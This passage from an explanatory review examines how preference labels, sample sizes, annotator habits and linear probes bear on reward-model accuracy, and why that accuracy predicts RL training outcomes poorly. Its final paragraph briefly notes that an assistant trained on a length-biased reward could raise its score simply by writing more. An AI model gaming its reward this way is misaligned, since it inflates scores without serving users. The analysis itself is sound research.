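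Gooding and Mansoor's main experiment addresses a related question, which is what models learn from easy pairs. They trained four reward models from the same 13-billion-parameter network, each on a set of 2,000 summary comparisons. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one spanned the range of agreement in the full dataset, and one was chosen at random. They tested all four models on the same 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons.

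The model trained on the full range of agreement was the most accurate, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
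| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model learned more about factual consistency from the high-agreement pairs than from the full range, but less about coherence and relevance. This suggests that the pairs people agree on cover only part of what makes a summary good. The individual figures may not be reliable, because the models trained on the random and full-range sets differ by 0.34 on factual consistency, even though Gooding and Mansoor say the two sets had a similar spread of agreement. The results for summaries as a whole also don't show accuracy at each level of agreement, because the experiment varied agreement in the training data and used one mixed test.

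Using language models to identify clear pairs is cheap but risky. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, used three model votes for each pair. Where four human annotators reached a consensus, it matched 77.4 percent of the labels from unanimous model votes and 57.9 percent of those from split votes. The check covered only 100 pairs, so even a difference this large could be due to chance.

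The larger risk is that using models to select the pairs favors those models. Zhou and colleagues recalculated accuracy, giving more weight to pairs on which their two model judges, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B, were consistent. On helpfulness, the scores of eight prompted models rose by an average of 4.0 points, compared with 2.9 points for eight trained reward models. The two judges gained the most, 4.7 points each.

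The weighting reversed some rankings. Before weighting, Eurus, a trained 7-billion-parameter model, scored 81.8 percent and GPT-4o scored 81.5 percent. After weighting, Eurus scored 84.6 percent and GPT-4o scored 86.0 percent. Comparing zero-shot with trained rankers therefore requires people to decide which pairs are clear.

### How many pairs a comparison needs

Many published gaps are too small for the number of pairs behind them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95 percent margin for an accuracy m measured on n independent pairs:

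margin = 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

At 65 percent accuracy and 320 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points in either direction. Correcting for uniform label noise at 63 percent agreement widens it to about 10 points. A drop in accuracy made Bai and colleagues suspect that their sample of about 320 pairs was unrepresentative, but with margins this wide, the drop could be ordinary sampling error.

Comparing two rankers on the same pairs is more precise than comparing them on separate samples, because both benefit from an easy pair and both suffer from a bad label. Miller and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend it. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of pairs required. Let g be the gap in measured accuracy and d the share of pairs on which exactly one ranker matches the label. For an 80 percent chance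 of detecting the gap, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

A preference pair has only two options, so when the rankers choose differently, one of them matches the label. Researchers can measure d, the share of pairs on which the rankers differ, by running both rankers before collecting any labels.

If two rankers differ on 20 percent of pairs, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,900 pairs:

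7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0004) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,900

Each ranker would need about 8,800 pairs to detect the gap between accuracies of 65 and 67 percent if the rankers were tested on separate samples. If they are tested on the same pairs, detecting a 5-point gap takes only about 620 pairs, while a 1-point gap takes about 15,700. Two hundred shared pairs are enough to detect a gap of roughly 9 points, 320 a gap of 7, and 1,000 a gap of 4.

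Kotawala found that small gaps are a common problem on public leaderboards. On one, 11 of 40 comparisons between models had too few questions to meet this standard. Three of the five standard tools and formulas that Kotawala checked give half the required number of questions if a researcher adjusts their output for paired data in the obvious way.

These figures also assume independent pairs. The HH data contain several pairs from the same conversation, and about twenty workers supplied most of the labels, so a ranker that misjudges one worker's taste may fail on many pairs at once. Miller found that allowing for shared passages roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. If the same were true of a preference dataset, researchers would need nine times as many pairs.

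Label noise also increases the number of pairs needed to detect a gap. When labels are right 75.5 percent of the time, a measured gap of 2 points corresponds to a real gap of 3.9 points. Detecting that gap would take about 1,000 pairs with perfect labels, instead of 3,900 with the noisy ones.

Buying three labels per pair and using the majority would reduce the number of pairs needed to about 2,100, but it would take about 6,200 labels. Buying single labels for more pairs is therefore the cheaper way to establish that a gap exists, but it can't show how much label noise has shrunk the measured gap. Measuring that would still require larger panels of annotators for a few hundred of the pairs.

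## What preference training adds

Once researchers rule out label noise and sampling error, a trained preference model's lead over a zero-shot ranker could have three sources. Training may teach the model something new about what people prefer. It may teach the model the habits of the particular people who labelled its training data. Or it may improve elicitation, so that the model makes better use of what it learned in pretraining. All three can contribute at once, but they predict different results:

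| Explanation | Accuracy on annotators left out of training | Labels needed | Simple readout of the unchanged pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | Gain carries over | Many | Stays well below the trained model |
| Annotators' habits | Gain shrinks, unless the new annotators share the habits | Few for a simple habit | Comes close if the habit is simple |
| Better elicitation | Gain carries over | Few | Comes close to the trained model |

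### The habits of one group

Suppose that the two responses are equally good in 40 percent of preference pairs, and that annotators pick the longer one in 70 percent of those. A zero-shot ranker that ignores length matches half of these labels, and a trained model that has learned the habit matches 70 percent. Both match 80 percent of the labels on the other pairs:

zero-shot: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 68 percent

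trained: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 76 percent

The trained model gains 8 points of accuracy without becoming any better at judging response quality. That is slightly more than the corresponding real model gained on HH helpfulness in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

The gain depends on who supplies the test labels. If e is the share of equal pairs and h is the rate at which the test annotators choose the longer response on them, then:

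gain from the habit = e × (h − 0.5)

With new annotators who pick the longer response 60 percent of the time, the gain falls to 4 points. It disappears if they don't care about length, and becomes a loss of 8 points if they pick the shorter response 70 percent of the time. Testing on annotators left out of training therefore reveals habits that differ between the groups, but not habits that everyone shares.

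In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating the groups. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of the left-out labellers with 69.6 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so 19.6 of the 22.4 points gained over guessing carried over to the left-out labellers. Most of what the models learned was therefore not specific to the people in the training groups.

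However, the experiment had no zero-shot ranker, so the drop of 2.8 points could be a large part of what training added. If a zero-shot ranker had scored 65 percent on both groups, training would have added 7.4 points for the familiar labellers and 4.6 for the others. The familiar labellers' habits would then explain more than a third of their 7.4-point gain. But if the 72.4 percent figure includes training pairs, part of the drop comes from memorised labels rather than habits.

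The labellers probably also shared some habits. They had all done well on the same screening test, followed the same detailed instructions and asked questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate set of workers without the screening test, and these workers ranked the finished assistants much as the labellers did. But they came from the same vendors, and they judged the assistants' responses; their judgments were not used to test the reward models. The HH preference models were compared with a more distant group, Anthropic's researchers, and the agreement between them suggests that the models had learned more than the crowdworkers' quirks.

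A rule that always picks the longer response gives a separate check on the habit of favoring length. In the invented example, this rule would score 58 percent, provided that length is unrelated to quality in the other pairs. Its 8-point lead over guessing is then exactly what the habit adds to accuracy.

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, applied this rule to the HH data. The rule matched the annotators' choices in 51.8 percent of 8,000 training pairs and 52.9 percent of the 8,552 test pairs. Under the same assumption, a general preference for longer responses adds only 2 or 3 points on HH. Length could matter more than that if annotators favored opposite lengths in the helpfulness and harmlessness halves, because the effects would partly cancel. On the Chatbot Arena votes, where the rule scored 59.8 percent, a preference for longer responses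 could add nearly 10 points.

A low score for the length rule also doesn't test for other habits, such as favoring bullet points or a confident tone. Kirin notes that even measuring how much a ranker relies on length would require pairs matched for length or an analysis that accounts for it.

### How many labels training needs

Information theory gives a more precise version of the argument that a model needs few labels to select a concept it already holds. When each label independently matches the majority choice with probability p, the most information it can carry, in bits, is:

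1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If annotators agree 63 percent of the time and the noise is uniform, p is 75.5 percent and each label carries at most 0.2 bits. Five hundred labels then carry at most about 100 bits, the equivalent of 12 characters of plain text, and 5,000 labels carry the equivalent of about 120 characters. A full account of what people like would not fit in 120 characters. If training on 500 labels produces a large gain, the model must already have contained most of the detail.

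A small number of labels doesn't rule out habits, though, because a model could learn a rule as short as "pick the longer response" from a few hundred noisy labels. Needing many labels doesn't prove that training adds new knowledge either, since an inefficient training method might need thousands to find a concept the model already had.

Askell and colleagues tried to reduce the number of labels needed by using preference model pre-training, the extra stage of training on public comparisons that the HH preference models also went through. This stage used millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Each Wikipedia pair showed a page before and after editors removed suspected vandalism. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on small samples from seven tests. One contained human preferences between summaries, one involved choosing the most sensible continuation of an event,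 and five covered ethical judgements.

With 500 pairs, the extra stage significantly improved average accuracy for models above roughly 1 billion parameters, but didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, though less.

This is fairly good evidence for elicitation. Recognising vandalism on Wikipedia does little to help a model choose between two summaries, so some of the benefit probably came from learning a general way to turn the network's knowledge into a score. It also makes sense that larger models benefited more, because they have more knowledge to draw on. But millions of comparisons could also teach a model a lot about what people vote for, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary pretraining was enough.

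The format of the comparisons also mattered. When response A beat response B, Askell and colleagues trained the model to score "good: A" above "bad: A", and "bad: B" above "good: B", instead of scoring A above B. On average, this raised later accuracy by 5 points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000, compared with training on the original rankings. They suspect that a model trained on rankings has to unlearn part of one order before it can learn another. If so, preference training can leave a model with a ranking that fits one source of labels but interferes with learning from the next.

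Some of the benefit may have come from learning to recognise machine writing rather than from learning preferences. In another version of the extra stage, a language model wrote the worse comment in each Reddit pair. Training on these pairs transferred better to the continuation test and the summaries than training on pairs of human comments. Both tests contain text written by models, as Askell and colleagues point out, so recognising machine writing would help on them.

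Prompting is another check, because examples in a prompt leave the network's weights unchanged. Askell and colleagues found that prompting can beat fine-tuning when a dataset about alignment is very small. Their explanation is that a prompt indicates what kind of text to predict, while fine-tuning changes the model's predictions about text in general. This supports elicitation in those cases, but elicitation can't explain all of the gain on crowdworkers' labels, since the two examples in Lee and colleagues' prompts helped only on harmlessness.

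### Reading preferences from a frozen network

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that next-token prediction already produces a general reward model. This hidden reward ranks complete responses by likelihood, so it can't explain why other readouts of the same network do better.

Linear probes test such readouts directly. A linear probe works like the scoring head of a preference model, but researchers train it on the activations from one layer and leave the network itself unchanged.

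*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) compares probes trained on 500 labelled pairs with instruction-tuned models that judged pairs from a prompt, and with a classifier that learned from the same 500 pairs but could also adjust the network. The table shows results on HH, Nectar and UltraFeedback. GPT-4 labelled the last two, so only the HH column measures agreement with people.

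| Model and method | HH | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B, prompted | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, linear probe | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, classifier | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B, prompted | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

The small model performs at about chance when prompted, and an automatic search for better prompts changed its accuracy by at most 0.2 points on any dataset. Yet a probe can recover useful information from its hidden states, so for a model of this size, much of the gain from training on 500 labels seems to come from eliciting information it already has. Letting the classifier adjust the network made no clear difference on HH but added 10 points on Nectar, so training on even 500 labels can sometimes achieve more than a linear readout of the frozen network.

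The result for the 14-billion-parameter model is harder to trust. It matched nearly 90 percent of the labels on Nectar but did slightly worse than guessing on HH, where the smaller and older Qwen2 7B had scored 61 to 72 percent in He and colleagues' experiment. The prompt may have suited one half of the HH data but not the other. The reported prompt search covered only the models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, so the HH column probably exaggerates how much of large models' ability zero-shot prompting misses.

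Galatolo and Beloucif report probe accuracies of 57 to 62 percent on HH across all their models. They consider this close to the limit, which they put at 63 percent. Trained preference models, however, have reached about 72 percent on the same dataset, so the probes fall at least 10 points short of that.

Probes were about as accurate on pretrained models as on versions with preference training. The pretrained version did slightly better for Llama 3.2 and slightly worse for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. This suggests that the developers' preference training added little information that a linear probe could extract. Memorised test data is unlikely to explain the probes' accuracy, at least for Nectar, because a probe on Llama 2, which Meta released four months before Nectar appeared, reached 78.3 percent.

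Kirin trained a linear probe on 32,000 HH pairs, 64 times as many labels as Galatolo and Beloucif used. The probe was trained on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs its layers four times for each token, and scored 61.5 percent on held-out pairs, which is at the top of Galatolo and Beloucif's range. Although the models differ, the comparison suggests that a linear probe reaches most of its attainable accuracy with the first few hundred labels.

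A small nonlinear network given the same hidden states scored 64.9 percent, so the frozen model contains some information that a linear probe misses. An earlier measurement used a flawed method that lowered all of its scores. In that measurement, a linear probe scored 55.5 percent on the pretrained version of Ouro, and 56.5 and 57.0 percent on two tuned versions. The scores were still close, which again suggests that tuning added little.

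More human labels eventually help. Galatolo and Beloucif used each probe to label up to 50,000 HH pairs, then trained assistants on the probe's labels. For four of the five models, the resulting assistant beat one trained directly on 500 human labels. Direct training matched it with between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels, and did better for every model with 5,000. The extra labels must have contributed something the probe's labels lacked. A Qwen model judged these comparisons, so the benefit can't have come only from learning individual crowdworkers' tastes, though its judgments may reflect some of their habits.

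Preference training may also remove information. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a set of preferences from people with varied cultural backgrounds. In pretrained models, the average hidden activations for chosen responses differed from those for rejected ones, but in the tuned versions this difference was much smaller or absent. They conclude that models tuned to one set of preferences are poor judges of others. Their evidence is a distance between averages rather than a loss of accuracy, but it is consistent with the idea that training partly teaches one group's taste.

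### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is also a trained model, so its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from a concept in the network. For example, with 2,048 hidden numbers and only 500 training pairs, a linear probe can almost always fit every training label, even if the labels are random. Testing on held-out pairs reveals this kind of memorisation.

Held-out accuracy does not prove that the network has a concept of preference. Suppose annotators usually reject responses that begin with an apology. A probe can detect the apology in any network that keeps track of the words in a response, and it can learn from the labels that such responses are usually rejected. The probe would then predict preferences on new pairs, although the network itself represents only the apology. This risk grows with the size of the probe and the number of labels.

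Several controls guard against this:

- Researchers can train the same probe on random labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed such control tasks in 2019. If a probe does nearly as well when items have arbitrary labels, it is powerful enough to learn the task by itself.
- They can train a probe on simple features of the text, such as length and word counts, or on a network with random weights. Only accuracy beyond this can count as evidence about pretraining.
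- They can keep the probe small and the labels few, then test it on other annotators and other kinds of prompt.

When Galatolo and Beloucif shuffled the labels in their plots of hidden numbers, the difference between chosen and rejected responses disappeared. This shows that the difference is connected to the labels, but a difference due to length or apologies would also have disappeared. Kirin compared the linear probe with a small model that used only differences in length and in the overall size of the hidden numbers. The probe was 8.6 points more accurate, so it had learned more than those two features. Kirin notes that this is a comparison with simple rules, not a control task.

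Errors in the test itself can distort accuracy results even more. The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2 percent accuracy for a small trained evaluator and 84.5 percent for a linear probe, but the current version withdraws both.

The evaluator strongly favoured whichever response came first, which in the test was always the preferred one. When Kirin repeated the test, the evaluator scored 94.9 percent in that order and 19.2 percent with the order reversed. Averaging its scores over both orders gave 64.7 percent.

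For the linear probe, each pair produced two rows of data, the chosen response's numbers minus the rejected one's and the reverse. Kirin had split the data by row, so some test rows were the reverse of training rows. A linear probe without a constant term that gets a row right also gets its reverse right, so memorising training rows raised the test score. Splitting the data by pair fixed this.

The corrected probe scores were then too low. The software had cut off the ends of long conversations, the only place where the two members of an HH pair differ. This made about 8 percent of the held-out pairs identical, and the scoring rule counted each one as an error. Keeping the end of each conversation and giving half a point for ties fixed this. Together, these corrections lowered accuracies that had appeared to be decisive evidence for a preference concept to the low sixties.

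### How much new knowledge is left?

Four measurements would divide the gain between the three explanations. Let z be the accuracy of the zero-shot ranker, f the accuracy of the best readout from the frozen pretrained network, and t the accuracy of the fully trained model, all on labels from people left out of training. Let s be the trained model's accuracy on new labels from the people who supplied its training data. If the two groups' labels are equally noisy and the zero-shot ranker does equally well on both, then:

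s − z = (s − t) + (t − f) + (f − z)

Better elicitation accounts for f − z, and habits that the two groups don't share account for s − t, leaving t − f for new knowledge. With invented accuracies of 64 percent for z, 67 for f, 70 for t and 72 for s, the total gain of 8 points consists of 3 points from elicitation, 2 from habits and 3 from new knowledge.

The estimate of new knowledge, t − f, is the least certain. It is too high if the two groups share habits that the readout has not learned, or if the frozen network contains knowledge in a form that the readout can't use. It is too low if the readout was powerful enough to learn part of the task itself.

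For the HH data, published results give only part of this sum. The best readouts of frozen networks score about 62 to 65 percent, compared with about 72 percent for trained preference models. That gap of 7 to 10 points combines any new knowledge with habits and with differences between the networks, since the probed models are mostly small. OpenAI's result suggests that habits specific to the training group account for about 3 points at most, but it comes from different people and prompts. Some of the gap on HH could therefore be new knowledge, but these results don't establish that.

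Probing a network before and after preference training gives more direct evidence. If the same kind of probe becomes more accurate, training has changed the hidden representation as well as the readout. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with ordinary language models on six qualities, including harmlessness, helpfulness and correctness. Each probe classified single responses, for example as harmful or harmless. Average scores ranged from 71 to 80 percent for the reward models and from 68 to 75 percent for the ordinary models.

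These averages are less informative than they look. Five reward models have the same score on complexity, 90.9 percent, and others share scores on correctness and verbosity. That would happen if their probes always predicted the most common label. If so, the ordinary models' lower scores on complexity may show only that their probes sometimes predicted other labels.

The harmlessness scores vary much more. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 80.4 percent, while probes on two reward models from the same family scored 86.5 and 90.9 percent. Preference training seems to have made harmfulness easier to read from those two reward models. But probes on two other reward models scored only 54.5 percent, little better than guessing and well below the ordinary models in the comparison, which scored 69 to 80 percent. The effect of preference training depends on what its labels cover, and training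 can make other distinctions harder to recover.

The comparison has two limitations. Huo and colleagues trained each probe on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labels, enough for it to learn part of the task itself. Also, most of the ordinary models were chat versions that had already received training after pretraining, so the comparison may understate what preference training adds to a model that has only been pretrained.

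### Accuracy and the results of training

Developers mostly use reward models to train assistants, so they might judge preference training by the assistants it produces. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tested how well a reward model's ranking accuracy predicts the improvement in a language model's responses. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using each of 13 reward models in turn.

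The rank correlation was below 0.4 for every language model, and in some cases negative. Nobody can observe the true quality of the responses directly, so another reward model estimated it. Results were similar when a GPT model judged the responses instead. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a margin of error from about −0.2 to 0.8, so no single figure is reliable. The pattern is more convincing because it recurred across model families and datasets, and it fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a less accurate reward model could produce the better assistant.

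Shang and colleagues explain the weak correlation by the way reinforcement learning changes a model. In a simplified setting, where changing one response's probability doesn't directly affect similar responses, training pushes each response up or down by:

push = probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose an assistant has three possible answers to the question about the wine stain. It suggests blotting 1 percent of the time (reward 1), the dry cleaner 30 percent of the time (reward 0.8) and scrubbing with hot water 69 percent of the time (reward −1). The average reward is −0.44, which gives these pushes:

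blotting: 0.01 × 1.44 ≈ 0.014

dry cleaner: 0.30 × 1.24 ≈ 0.37

The push towards the dry cleaner is about 26 times as strong, only because the assistant already gives that answer more often. Training can then get stuck on this mediocre answer for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the dry cleaner −1 as well, the average falls to −0.98, the push on the dry cleaner becomes slightly negative, and blotting is the only answer that training encourages. This reward model is less accurate, since it gives the dry cleaner and hot water the same score, but the assistant reaches the best answer sooner.

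Other errors have little effect on training, such as a wrong reward for a kind of response the assistant almost never writes. Ranking accuracy counts all of these errors equally, so Shang and colleagues tested a version that ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected response still scores below the assistant's average. This version usually predicted the results of training better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

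Huo and colleagues report that their probe scores correlate strongly with the quality of the trained assistants. That would make probes more useful than ranking accuracy for choosing a reward model, although the repeated scores make it unclear what the averages measure.

Preference accuracy is still relevant to whether a model can recognise what people prefer, but it doesn't establish that the model makes a good training signal. For example, the 8 points of accuracy from the length habit are real for the annotators who have that habit, yet an assistant trained on that reward could raise its score on many prompts just by writing more.
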